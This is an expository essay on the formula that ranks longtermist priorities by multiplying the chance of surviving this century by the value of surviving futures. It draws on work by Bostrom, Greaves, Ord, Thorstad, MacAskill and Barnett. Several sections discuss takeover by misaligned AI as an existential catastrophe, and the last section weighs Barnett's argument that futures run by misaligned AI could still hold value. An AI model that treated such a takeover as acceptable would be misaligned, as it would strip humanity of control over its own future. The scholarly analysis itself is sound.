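# Splitting AI's stakes into the chance of survival and the value of surviving futures

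## Expected value and the worth of the long-term future

The expected value of the long-term future is an estimate of how good that future will be, averaged over the ways it might go. Philosophers who write about the risks of artificial intelligence often split it into two factors. One is the survival probability, the chance that no event this century locks in a future worth close to nothing. The other is the value given survival, which is how good the future can be expected to be without such an event, as a share of how good it could feasibly be. Work to stop AI systems from seizing power mostly aims to raise the survival probability, while work to give a surviving society better laws and institutions mostly aims to raise the value given survival. Putting both factors in one formula lets people compare the two kinds of work in the same unit.

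### Expected value and conditional expectation

An expected value is an average of the possible results, with each result weighted by its probability. Take an orchard with a 30% chance of a late frost. A frost leaves 10 tonnes of apples. Without one, the crop is equally likely to be 100 tonnes or 60. The three outcomes have probabilities of 30%, 35% and 35%, so the expected crop is

0.30 × 10 + 0.35 × 100 + 0.35 × 60 = 59 tonnes.

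The 59-tonne figure is for comparing plans, though no single year yields that amount. A grower who cares only about the long-run average should pick the plan with the highest expected crop.

The grower can also get there in two steps. The average crop in frost-free years alone is 80 tonnes. Statisticians call this a conditional expectation, the expected value given that something is the case. For frost years the conditional expectation is 10 tonnes. Weighting each by its probability gives 0.70 × 80 + 0.30 × 10, which is 59 again. The same holds for any quantity V and any event A:

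E[V] = P(A) × E[V | A] + P(not A) × E[V | not A]

Here E[V] is the expected value of V, P(A) is the probability of A, and the vertical bar means "given". The two-factor split of the future comes from this rule, with survival as A.

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023 working paper; published in *The Monist* in 2024) points out that an expected value is always relative to a particular probability distribution, which might be one person's degrees of belief, the probabilities that the available evidence supports, or some kind of objective chance. For frost, these three are fairly close because there are decades of weather records. There are no comparable records for the long-term future, so the probabilities in this field are judgements, and informed people's judgements differ a lot.

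### Choosing a zero point and a unit

The value of a civilisation has no obvious zero or unit, so anyone who wants to put a number on it must choose both. Temperature scales involve the same choices: Celsius and Fahrenheit set zero at different temperatures and use degrees of different sizes.

The choice of unit and zero point does not affect which action comes out best. Suppose the grower can afford one improvement. Heaters would cut the chance of a ruinous frost, which leaves a crop of 10 tonnes, from 30% to 20%. Better pruning would leave the frost risk alone but raise the average frost-free crop from 80 tonnes to 89. The expected crop is 0.80 × 80 + 0.20 × 10 = 66 tonnes with heaters and 0.70 × 89 + 0.30 × 10 = 65.3 tonnes with pruning, so heaters are slightly better. Measuring in kilograms multiplies both figures by a thousand, and counting only tonnes above the 50 that cover the orchard's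 costs lowers them to 16 and 15.3. Heaters remain better in both cases. In general, a positive affine transformation, which replaces every value v with av + b where a is positive, turns each expectation E[v] into aE[v] + b and so preserves the order of the options.

Moving the zero point in only part of the calculation can change which option ranks higher. If the grower subtracts 50 from the crops in frost-free years but forgets to do so in frost years, heaters score 26 and pruning scores 30.3, so pruning wins even though nothing about the orchard has changed. This mistake is easier to make with futures than with apples, because one person may estimate how good survival would be and another how bad a catastrophe would be, each using a different zero point.

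The same improvement can correctly be described by different percentages, depending on where zero is set. Heaters raise the expected crop by 12% if the grower counts from zero tonnes, but by 78% if the grower counts from break-even. So a claim that one future is "twice as good" as another is meaningless unless the zero point is specified.

*Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays that the philosopher William MacAskill wrote partly with Fin Moorhouse, sets out the usual scale for valuing the long-term future. Human extinction with no morally valuable successor has a value of 0. The best feasible future has a value of 1, and is defined as a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, as judged by a well-informed observer. Values in between are set by comparison with gambles. For example, a future is worth 0.3 if a guarantee of it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 30%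 chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction.

Anyone who rates a pleasant, prosperous future at 0.1 on this scale must also hold, perhaps without noticing, that an 11% chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guarantee of the pleasant one. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that such judgments are unintuitive. They also distinguish thinking a gamble better from thinking it right to take, since someone may think it wrong to risk other people's lives for a better average outcome.

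The scale exists only for moral views whose ranking of uncertain prospects meets the four conditions of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's expected utility theorem. The ranking must be complete, so that it compares any two prospects. It must be transitive, so that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. It must be continuous, which rules out outcomes so good or so terrible that even the smallest chance of them would outweigh everything else. And mixing two prospects with the same third one must not change their order. A view that treats some futures as incomparable fails the first condition, and MacAskill sets such views aside without calling them unreasonable.

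### Existential catastrophe is wider than extinction

The best-known definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2013 that an existential risk threatens either to end Earth-originating intelligent life too early or to drastically and permanently ruin what that life could have become. The second half of the definition matters because extinction alone is a poor guide to what people in the field fear. Greaves gives several reasons for this. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, because the universe will run down, so only early extinction can be the worry. The disappearance of *Homo sapiens* need not be a loss if descendants or other beings with equally valuable lives take its place. And some outcomes in which humans survive look about as bad as extinction.

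Nearly everything worth having could be lost without human extinction, as two cases show. In the first, a totalitarian regime uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, and nearly everyone who lives afterwards lives badly. The second comes from *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper against treating risk reduction as the only priority. A misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, disempowers humanity and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves some humans much as people today conserve giant pandas.

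Greaves prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that permanently reduces the expected value of humanity's future by a large fraction, which is close to an earlier proposal by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord. Greaves rejects a definition based on losing the best possible future, using the example of a global dictatorship that has a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best future is still possible under the dictatorship, so that definition would not count the takeover as a catastrophe. But if the future was worth 0.4 in expectation before the takeover, and is now worth 0.4 if the regime falls and nothing otherwise, its expected value has dropped to 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004, a loss of 99%. Greaves measures the fraction lost relative to immediate, painless extinction. Because the definition compares differences in value, it works wherever the zero point is set.

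The words "brings about" also need care. Suppose the dictatorship is permanent but only its inner circle knows this, and the public finds out years later. The public's estimate of the future's value collapses on the day of the discovery, but the catastrophe was the takeover, which the discovery only revealed. For this reason, Greaves asks how the future would go if an event happened, rather than how pessimistic a person should become on hearing of it.

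Greaves suggests that 90% would count as a "large fraction" and that 50% would also be reasonable. The two-factor split uses a much stricter test. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement to MacAskill's series from the research organisation Forethought, counts a future as near-worthless only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, where the best feasible future is 100%. An event that permanently halved the expected value of the future could be an existential catastrophe by Greaves's definition, but by Forethought's, humanity would have survived it and the value given survival would be lower. Two people could therefore agree about everything that might happen and still report different survival probabilities, only because they use different thresholds. The strict definition, that an existential catastrophe destroys all or nearly all of the value the long-term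 future could have had, suits the split better.

### Bostrom's case for putting survival first

Strong longtermism is the view that the most important feature of today's most important decisions is their effect on the long-term future. Many moral theories lead to it, including some that are neither utilitarian nor indifferent to risk.

For people who hold such a view, the classic argument about what to do is Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). It begins by estimating how many potential lives are lost when space settlement is delayed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10¹³ stars. Bostrom takes an estimate that advanced technology could draw 10⁴² computer operations per second from the resources around each star, and another that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. On these figures, the supercluster could support some 10³⁸ simulated human lives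 per century, so each second of delay loses about 10²⁹. For readers who doubt that simulated people would count, Bostrom repeats the calculation with ten billion biological humans around each star and still finds a loss of more than ten trillion potential lives per second.

Bostrom argues that these stakes make reducing existential risk more important than developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything people do now might shift the date of settlement by years or decades. If a civilisation could use these resources for a billion years, and value builds up evenly over that time, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of the total. Reducing the risk of never getting there by one percentage point gains 1% of the total. On this reasoning, Bostrom estimates that a reduction of one percentage point in existential risk would be worth a delay of more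 than ten million years, and concludes that for standard utilitarians "priority number one, two, three and four" should be to reduce existential risk.

Given its premises, the comparison of safety with speed holds up well, and it does not require strict utilitarianism. According to Bostrom, it requires only that some significant part of what matters keeps adding up as the number of good lives grows, and that goods do not count for much less just because they are in the far future. The comparison weakens considerably for someone who cares only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. On that view, extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years of life from each of the roughly six billion people alive in 2003. That would be a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease, but it would no longer dwarf everything else. If some of those people might live long enough to share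 in the settlement of space, the stakes for them rise again, but the case for speed also becomes stronger.

Bostrom's argument has a gap, however, that matters more here than the choice of moral theory. He compares the chance of reaching the stars with the date of reaching them, but hardly considers how good the resulting civilisation would be. He assumes that the lives in it would be worth living, and calls this a weak assumption. That is enough to show that safety should take priority over speed, but not over efforts to make the civilisation better, because he never estimates the value of such efforts.

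Bostrom had already turned this priority into a rule called Maxipok in 2002, and he restated it in 2013. Under this rule, anyone trying to do good impartially should maximize the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning one without existential catastrophe. Taken literally, the rule makes survival nearly the whole task, but Bostrom intended it only as a rule of thumb.

*Beyond Existential Risk* gives a case where the rule of thumb, Maxipok, fails. In it, terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of human extinction this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less moral diversity, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all later times. Creating the government would therefore lower the future's expected value from 99% to 95% of what it would be with neither the risk nor the government. Following Maxipok would still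 mean creating the government. One invented case doesn't refute a rule of thumb, which only has to give good answers more often than the alternatives. How often Maxipok does so depends largely on whether Dichotomy is true, the claim that most possible futures are either nearly worthless or nearly as good as one another.

### How advanced AI bears on both factors

Advanced AI could cause the catastrophe, through a takeover by misaligned systems or by giving a dictatorship the means to make itself permanent. It could also determine what the surviving futures are like. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do about everything a human mind can, might enforce a constitution indefinitely, because digital agents can copy themselves exactly, keep backups in many places and reload the originals to check that their goals have not drifted. *Beyond Existential Risk* rates a lock-in of this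 general kind this century as at least as likely as extinction. It lists the legal rights of digital beings and the division of resources in space among the things that early decisions could fix permanently. In the essay *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possibilities spread, to shrink by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. This is one philosopher's estimate, and nobody can check it yet. If it is roughly right, most of what this century settles about the long-term future will depend on something other than the risks that dominate discussions of survival.

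## Deriving the product of survival probability and value given survival

The rule for conditional expectations splits the expected value of the long-term future into a sum of two terms, one for worlds that survive this century and one for worlds that don't. *The Basic Case for Better Futures*, by MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell, turns that sum into a single product. The algebra takes about a page, and most of its steps depend on an assumption that reasonable people could reject.

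### From a sum to a product

MacAskill and Trammell measure value by how much better or worse the universe is because of intelligent life that began on Earth. They then split the expected value of an action by date, with 2100 as the dividing line:

EV = EV(near-term) + EV(future)

Adding the parts like this requires value to be at least roughly time-separable, so that what happens before 2100 contributes the same amount whatever happens later. Value isn't time-separable on some moral views. For example, if a world's value is the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, the contribution of a happy person in 2050 depends on how many people come afterwards and how happy they are, so nobody can work out the near-term part on its own.

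For views that allow the split, longtermism implies that the best action overall must be close to the best for the time after 2100, so we can set the near-term part aside and compare actions on EV(future) alone. Someone who rejects longtermism has to keep the near-term part, and it could change which action is best. For example, what follows does not count the years before 2100 that people would gain if we prevented a pandemic that would kill everyone in 2040.

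The next line applies the rule for conditional expectations:

EV(future) = P(survival) × EV(future | survival) + P(no survival) × EV(future | no survival)

Here "survival" means survival this century. This line is an identity and assumes nothing new. The assumption comes when MacAskill and Trammell set EV(future | no survival) to zero. At first they do so by definition: extinction has a value of 0, and "survival" means that nothing has happened by 2100 to lock in a future of value 0. The second term disappears, which leaves

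EV(future) = P(survival) × EV(future | survival)

Risk analysts take the same shortcut with losses. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI might cause a civilisational disaster, writes expected loss as the probability of an event times the average loss if it happens. This formula is correct only if there is no loss without the event. Otherwise, the analyst must add the probability that the event does not happen times the average loss in that case. Similarly, if the future after a catastrophe has positive or negative value, the calculation must include the second term, which is the probability of catastrophe times that value.

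Reaching 2100 doesn't guarantee that civilisation will last long after it. So MacAskill and Trammell split the surviving worlds again, according to whether civilisation also lasts for a much longer period, say the next billion years:

EV(future) = P(survival) × P(later survival | survival) × EV(future | survival in both periods)
\+ P(survival) × P(no later survival | survival) × EV(future | survival this century only)

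They drop the second line as roughly zero because longtermists think almost all expected value lies in the very distant future, which a civilisation that dies out early never reaches. This is the most fragile step in the derivation. If civilisation is almost certain to end within a few thousand years, the line they drop contains nearly all the value.

Finally, let q stand for the chance of later survival given survival this century. MacAskill and Trammell assume that none of the actions under comparison changes q. In that case q multiplies the value of every option by the same number, and dividing it out cannot change their order, just as measuring apples in kilograms cannot make pruning better than heaters. The result is

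EV(future) / q ≈ P(survival) × EV(future | survival in both periods) = S × F

where S is the survival probability and F the value given survival. Because of that division, S × F ranks actions but does not say what the future is worth. If S is 0.8, F is 0.1 and q is 0.5, the product is 0.08, while the expected value of the future is 0.04.

The ranking goes wrong if an action changes q. Suppose one project raises S from 0.80 to 0.81, and another leaves S and F alone but raises q from 0.50 to 0.51. The first project raises the expected value of the future from 0.0400 to 0.0405, and the second raises it to 0.0408. The second project is better, but ranking by S × F gives it a score of zero because it changes neither S nor F.

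### Why the threshold is near zero instead of zero

If only futures worth exactly zero counted as failures to survive, S would be close to 1 and almost all existing work on existential risk would count as work on F. MacAskill and Trammell point out that, on many views, a future under misaligned AI is very unlikely to be worth exactly zero. It might contain a little wellbeing, if only among the humans the AI preserves. Preventing an AI takeover would then count as improving the futures in which humanity survives, which is not how people in the field describe it.

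They therefore replace survival with "survival*", which means that nothing has happened that essentially guarantees a future whose value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. They think this captures what people mean in practice by "no existential catastrophe".

With this change, the term they dropped is only approximately zero, but the error is small. Suppose every catastrophe left a future worth 0.001, the most the threshold allows. If S is 0.8, the missing term is 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0002. That is 0.25% of the product if F is 0.1, and 2.5% if F is 0.01. Even 2.5% is far less than the disagreement about either factor.

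The word "essentially" is a bigger problem, because MacAskill and Trammell don't quantify it. Greaves's dictatorship, for example, has a 1% chance of being overthrown. If a 99% chance of lasting is close enough to a guarantee, the takeover counts as a catastrophe, even though the future it leaves has an expected value of 0.004, four times the threshold.

The threshold also means that similar events can lower different factors. An AI takeover lowers S if it leads to a future worth 0.05% of the best feasible one, but counts as survival and lowers F if that future is worth 0.5%. The same goes for human coups. MacAskill and Trammell concede that this is unintuitive, but say they couldn't think of a better division. They considered separating futures under human control from all others, but found the line very blurry. Futures without human control also wouldn't all be worth about zero, and MacAskill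 and Trammell think some people should try to improve those futures.

Defining value as a difference made to the universe has a stranger consequence if aliens would otherwise have settled this part of the cosmos and used it well. A worthless AI that spread from Earth and displaced them would leave the universe much worse off than if nothing had spread from Earth. The value of that future would be far below zero, so the takeover would count as survival. MacAskill and Trammell don't want their argument for F to depend on relabelling AI takeover as survival, so in cases involving aliens they move the zero point to a takeover by a spreading, non-sentient AI with some valueless goal.

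### Why F has to be positive

"Near zero" means within 0.1 percentage points of zero in either direction. A future full of suffering is far below zero, so it counts as survival and lowers F. S-risks, the risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, therefore fall under F, although many people would call such an outcome an existential catastrophe.

If these futures were likely enough or bad enough, F would be negative, and raising S would do harm. With F at −0.05, raising S from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers the product from −0.040 to −0.045. MacAskill and Trammell assume that F is currently positive, so that a higher S is an improvement. The derivation works for either sign, so a person who expects the future to contain more bad than good can accept it and conclude that people should raise F above zero before anyone raises S.

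### Value as the area under a curve

There is an older way to split the value of the future into two factors, and it starts from a graph. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, draws the future as a curve. Its height at time t, written v(t), is the value humanity is producing at that moment, in units of value per year. The curve runs from the present to τ, the date when humanity's future ends. The total value of the future is the area underneath:

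V = ∫₀^τ v(t) dt = v̄ × τ

where v̄ is the average height. For a classical utilitarian, the height is happiness minus suffering at that time, but it could also include knowledge or art, or a penalty for inequality. Ord relies on time-separability too, so his curve is no use to someone who cares about average wellbeing across everyone who will ever live. It does work for a view that takes the average among the people alive at each moment and adds those averages up.

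In an online comment on the framework, MacAskill read v̄ × τ as showing two main ways to improve the future. We can raise its average value (v̄), which his book *What We Owe the Future* calls positive trajectory change, or make it last longer (τ), which the book calls ensuring civilisational survival. He complained that the phrase "existential risk" blurs the two together. He also thought duration is plausibly all or nothing, since humanity will probably either go extinct within about a thousand years or last for billions, whereas average value could fall anywhere between the best and the worst possible.

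That suggestion about duration connects the older split to the newer one. For any single future, V = v̄ × τ is exact. The expected value of a product, however, equals the product of the expected values only when the two quantities are uncorrelated, so in general it is wrong to multiply expected average value by expected duration. But if duration has just two possible lengths, one negligibly short and the other equal to T, then

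E[V] ≈ P(long future) × T × E[v̄ | long future]

T is the same for every option, so it drops out of any comparison, leaving a probability times a conditional value, as in S × F. The two splits still classify some futures differently. A worthless dictatorship that lasts a billion years has a long duration and a very low average value, so it would be a trajectory problem under MacAskill's comment, but it is a failure to survive under the near-zero threshold.

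Ord uses the curve to compare several idealised changes to the future:

| Change | Effect on the curve | Gain in value |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement by δt years | Humanity reaches every level δt years sooner, and the end date stays put | about (v at the end − v now) × δt |
| Speed-up by a factor γ | Everything happens γ times as fast, and the end date stays put | about (v at the end − v̄) × (1 − 1/γ) × τ |
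| Gain of δv | The curve rises by the same amount everywhere | δv × τ |
| Enhancement by a factor γ | The curve rises by the same percentage everywhere | (γ − 1) × v̄ × τ |
| Raising near-term survival by a factor γ | The shape stays the same, but humanity is more likely to get to live it out | (γ − 1) × v̄ × τ |

The last two rows have the same formula. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% multiplies it by 1.0125, so it is worth as much as making every future moment 1.25% better. This is S × F in different notation, so a given percentage increase in either factor increases the product by the same percentage. Ord gets this simple result by placing all of the near-term risk at the present moment and treating the value after a catastrophe as zero.

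An advancement is different because its value does not grow with the length of the future. If humanity lasts a million years and spends most of them at a high, steady level of value, reaching everything one year sooner is worth about as much as improving the chance of survival by one part in a million. Ord thinks the improvement in survival looks much more achievable. If faster progress also brings the end forward by a year, perhaps because civilisation invents the technology that destroys it sooner, humanity loses a year at today's level of value. This supports Bostrom's conclusion that safety matters more than speed, without relying on his estimates of how many people the stars could support.

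Ord adds a condition that the S × F formula does not show. An improvement is a true enhancement only if it would never have happened otherwise. If later generations would have made the same reform in 2200, making it now adds only the benefit up to 2200. He thinks efforts to prevent existential catastrophe meet this condition more easily, because such catastrophes are by definition irreversible, or nearly so. Anyone estimating a change in F should therefore first ask how much of it would have happened anyway.

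### What happens if the risk never goes away

Ord's curve and the S × F model both concentrate on the risk in our own time. The philosopher David Thorstad asks what follows if later centuries are just as dangerous. His paper *High risk, low reward* begins with a Simple Model that he credits to Ord. Each century of human existence is worth v. Each century carries the same probability r of extinction, and nothing after extinction has any value. The chance of getting through the next i centuries is (1 − r) multiplied by itself i times, so the world is worth

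v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

With r at 20%, that comes to four centuries' worth of value. With r at 0.1%, it is 999.

Suppose someone removes this century's risk completely but can do nothing about the risk in later centuries. If r is 20%, humanity is now certain to complete this century, which is worth v, and then has the same prospects as before, which are worth 4v. The total rises from 4v to 5v, so eliminating a one-in-five chance of extinction gains the value of a single century. If r is 2%, the total rises from 49v to 50v, which is the same gain. More generally, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f × v, whatever the level of risk. When r is higher, there is more risk to remove now but the future after this century is worth less, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly.

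A cut of a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when r is higher. Taking one percentage point off this century's risk is worth 0.05v when r is 20% and 0.5v when r is 2%.

Thorstad then considers two ways that reducing existential risk could still have astronomical value. First, later centuries may be worth more than this one. If the value of a century grows with the square of its distance from now, a 10% relative cut in this century's risk is worth 49,950v when the risk is 0.2% per century, but only 4.5v when it is 20%. Even cubic growth, which might describe a civilisation expanding through space in every direction, gives just 60.5v at 20%. Second, people today may be able to cut risk in every future century at once. At 20%, a 10% cut across all centuries is worth 5v/9, and even a 90% cut is worth only 45v. So people who think existential risk is very high have the most trouble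 showing that reducing it is astronomically valuable, unless they expect the danger to pass.

The Simple Model is compatible with the two-factor split. With r at 20%, S is 0.8 and the future given survival is worth 5v, which multiply to 4v. But MacAskill and Trammell also discard futures that end too soon and keep those that last a billion years, and that step fails in this model. Thorstad (2023) observes in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting a billion years, or ten million centuries, requires a risk per century below two in a million. If the risk stays at 20%, the short futures that MacAskill and Trammell discard make up almost all of the 4v.

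The solution is to define F as the expected value of the future given survival this century, however long that future lasts, and not to divide by q. The product still holds, and the only change is that estimates of F must account for later risk. On pessimistic assumptions, F would then be a tiny fraction of the value of the best feasible future.

### The time of perils

The usual reply to Thorstad is that risk is high now but will soon drop to a low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries. The idea goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who called this dangerous stage the time of perils. *High risk, low reward* models it as N centuries at the high risk r, followed by a permanently lower risk. If there are two perilous centuries with a 20% risk in each, and the risk is 0.1% per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the later risk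 is only 0.01%, the cut is worth 160 centuries. But if the perils last twenty centuries and the later risk is 0.1%, the same cut is worth 0.4 centuries.

Thorstad compares two people who face a 20% chance of dying each day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. Whoever survives can expect a long and happy life. The first person has a 64% chance of reaching Monday and should spend heavily on staying alive. The second is almost certain to die within weeks whatever precautions they take today, and might as well enjoy the time left.

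So the reply works only if the period of peril is short and the risk afterward is very low. Thorstad considers three reasons to expect this and finds none sufficient. One is that humanity might become wiser, for example by acting as a single community instead of rival nations. But China and India each hold more than 15% of the world's population, so unification would multiply the number of people their governments answer for by less than seven. Thorstad argues that even a twentyfold increase would fall orders of magnitude short of what is needed.

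Rich societies might also spend more on safety. In an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, risk rises with growth and then falls. Thorstad objects that the model ties risk to consumption, whereas the feared dangers from AI and bioterrorism come from advances in technology. Finally, people might settle other planets. That would protect against asteroids, but Ord puts natural risk at one in ten thousand over the next century and total risk at one in six. A few colonists on Mars would do little to stop a superintelligent machine that controlled all life on Earth.

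These criticisms are mostly persuasive, but Thorstad sets aside the argument that matters most for AI, which is that AI itself might end the time of perils, perhaps by placing civilisation under a single entity able to manage existential risks. He says in a footnote that the issues are too difficult to settle in one paper. If AGI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, as MacAskill thinks it might, the technology behind much of this century's danger could also make later centuries very safe. The constitution could be good or terrible, so low risk in later centuries would be no reason to expect a high F.

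The time of perils hypothesis can affect the calculation even if it is unlikely. Suppose there is a 1% chance that risk will fall to 0.01% per century after this one and a 99% chance that it will stay at 20% forever. Eliminating this century's risk is worth 2,000 centuries in the first case and one in the second, for an average of about 21. Almost all of that average comes from the 1% chance. If that chance is 0.1% instead, the average falls to about 3, and it is hard to imagine evidence that would distinguish a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance.

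*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues against such tiny probabilities. It cites the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks that with so much uncertainty it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. If Beckstead is right, q is not tiny, and MacAskill and Trammell can reasonably discard the futures that end early.

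A report by Arvo Muñoz Morán for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, examines how much the value of reducing extinction risk depends on assumptions like these. It combines five paths for value (constant, linear, quadratic, cubic, and rapid growth up to a cap) with four paths for risk (constant, one perilous period, two perilous periods, and steady decay). It counts in years instead of centuries and lets a reduction in risk last for any length of time. With that length held fixed, the value of cutting risk by one part in ten thousand varies by a factor of about 100 million across the twenty combinations.

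Growth in value accounts for much of this spread. With one perilous period, switching from constant to cubic growth multiplies the result by 11 million, while adding a second perilous period reduces it by only about a quarter. How long the reduction in risk lasts can change the result by a factor of up to 30. Muñoz Morán suspects that few real interventions would work for more than 50 years. The report leaves actions that improve the path of value itself to a separate analysis, so it doesn't show whether they would be better than reducing risk.

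All twenty combinations give finite answers, partly because risk in the time-of-perils scenarios never falls below one in ten thousand per year. A reader commenting under the report questioned this assumption. At that rate, a civilisation that had already lasted two million years after its perils would have a chance of about 10⁻⁴³ of lasting another million, which seems absurd. Another comment suggests treating the risk as constant but unknown, so that the longer civilisation lasts, the more likely it is that the risk was low all along. If every level of risk per century from 0 to 100% is equally likely at the outset, a civilisation that has survived to the nth century has a 1/(n + 1) chance of extinction in that century, which is 1/2 in the first and 1/3 in the second. If every century has the same value, the expected value of the future then has no upper limit, but it grows very slowly,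 reaching only about 16 centuries' worth after a billion years.

### Whether lasting risk changes the choice between S and F

MacAskill replies to the worry about lasting risk by arguing that it doesn't affect his comparison. If civilisation will probably end soon after 2100 anyway, there is less future both to save and to improve, so the values of raising S and raising F fall together.

This holds in the Simple Model. With risk at 20% in every century, adding one percentage point to S is worth 0.01 × 5v = 0.05v. Making every century 1.25% better is worth 0.0125 × 4v, which is also 0.05v. If the risk instead falls to 0.1% per century after this one, the future given survival is worth 1,000v instead of 5v, and each improvement is worth 10v. Both are 200 times as valuable as before, so they are still worth the same as each other. Thorstad accepts a similar point in *High risk, low reward*,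 where he suggests that uncertainty about how long the future will last should also lower the value of other efforts to improve it.

The time-of-perils reply and MacAskill's reply therefore concern different questions. The time-of-perils reply bears on whether work for the long-term future is far more valuable than, say, preventing malaria now, which depends on how much future there is to protect. MacAskill's reply concerns how people who have already chosen to work on the long-term future should divide their efforts between S and F, so it doesn't help someone decide between AI safety and malaria nets. Someone could accept all of Thorstad's pessimism, give up the claim of astronomical value, and still have to choose between S and F.

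His reply is exactly right only for improvements that begin at once and last as long as civilisation does. Rules for space settlement, for example, might start to matter only after ten centuries. If the risk is 20% in every century, 11% of the future's expected value lies that far ahead, compared with 99% if the risk is 0.1%. The higher risk therefore divides the value of such rules by a factor about nine times as large as the one for raising S. Lasting risk has the opposite effect on the relative value of improvements that fade. A better constitution that survives for three centuries covers about half of all expected value when the risk is 20%, and 0.3% when it is 0.1%. Many proposals for raising F would either take effect late or fade, so estimates of later risk can matter to the comparison.

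People might also try to lower later risk, which the S × F model rules out by holding q constant. On Thorstad's figures, with risk at 20%, a 10% cut in every century is worth more than five times as much as a 10% cut in this century alone. MacAskill and Trammell say that they left this possibility out to keep the argument simple, and that including it would probably strengthen the case for F, because making later centuries safer would resemble work on F more than work on S. That seems right for attempts to make human decision-making wiser or more competent. It is less convincing for space settlement, which could greatly reduce later risk if the settlements' fates were largely independent, even with settlers no wiser than people are today.

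## What a future after catastrophe is worth

The product S × F leaves out the worlds in which catastrophe happens. Putting them back takes a third quantity, Z, the value after catastrophe, which is the expected value of the future if catastrophe happens. With V for the expected value of the long-term future, the full formula is

V = S × F + (1 − S) × Z

F and Z both cover the whole future after 2100, however long it lasts, so neither needs dividing by the chance of later survival.

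Averting a catastrophe replaces a future worth Z with one worth F, so the gain is F − Z rather than F. If F is 0.1, raising the chance of survival S from 0.80 to 0.81 increases the expected value V by 0.001 when Z is zero, 0.0006 when Z is 0.04, and 0.0014 when Z is −0.04.

Making failure less bad is a third way to add value. If S is 0.8, adding 0.01 to Z raises V by 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002, twice as much as adding one percentage point to S when F is 0.1 and Z is zero. But that is a large improvement, since it would make failed futures a tenth as good as surviving ones. If S is only 0.2, the same improvement adds 0.008, so people who expect catastrophe have the most reason to care about Z.

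Z averages over catastrophes that may leave very different futures, so someone who works on a single risk, such as asteroids, should subtract the value of the future after that catastrophe rather than Z.

Forethought's strict test makes Z almost irrelevant, because any aftermath whose value isn't close to zero counts toward F. But people often sort futures by event instead, counting human extinction and AI takeover as catastrophe and everything else as survival, and then Z can be far from zero.

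### Futures run by misaligned AI

An asteroid that killed everyone would leave Earth without a civilisation, but an AI that did so would still exist and might build its own civilisation and settle the galaxy. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, calls this a "catastrophe of replacement" and denies that Bostrom's argument for safety over speed applies to it. He thinks the stakes are the lives of the eight billion people alive now, many of whom could be saved by faster medical progress. He would accept a one-year delay in AI to cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay to cut it by one point, since nearly a billion people would die in the meantime of diseases and ageing that AI might have helped to cure.

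Barnett treats F − Z as roughly zero for AI takeover. The long-term future then gives no reason to prefer either outcome, so the comparison depends only on the years before 2100. But replacement guarantees only that something will use the resources. Whether that use has any value depends on what the AIs are like and what they want.

The usual argument for a Z near zero starts from the idea that human values are fragile, so an agent with slightly different values would create a future of virtually no value. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out this reasoning before criticising the wider case. One of its examples is an AI that only aims to maximise a company's revenue. The company might profit until the AI gained enough power to pursue revenue in ruinous ways. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has a similar worry. He writes that people who feel warmly towards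 AI successors tend to picture them as children, but that it would be just as accurate to picture an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe.

Matthew Barnett gives his fullest reply in an earlier essay, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024). He argues that even an AI with an absurd goal could be conscious and take satisfaction in achieving it, much as a person enjoys owning a luxury watch. Consciousness may be common among complex minds. Octopuses and humans both seem to have it, though their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, and under most scientific theories, consciousness does not require biology. He also doesn't expect AIs' goals to be random, since developers train AI systems largely on human writing, which is full of human ideas about what is valuable.

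Barnett also argues that F is lower than people think. Few humans are total utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and many would rather preserve wild nature than replace it with computers full of happy minds. He expects people who control aligned AI to spend most of their wealth on their own consumption. He concludes that alignment work is plausibly about neutral for a total utilitarian.

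Even a low Z can make a difference. If F is 0.1, an AI future worth 0.05 would halve the value of preventing takeover. The lower someone's estimate of F, the less an AI civilisation would have to achieve to match it.

However, comparing ordinary consumption on each side may matter little. Suppose people spend 5% of their resources on whatever is morally best and 95% on consumption that yields a thousandth as much value per unit. The 5% then supplies 98% of the total value. The comparison would therefore depend mainly on whether AIs would devote a similar share to something equally good, and their satisfaction from making paperclips would add little. Barnett's argument is much stronger if the best uses of resources are only a few times better than typical ones.

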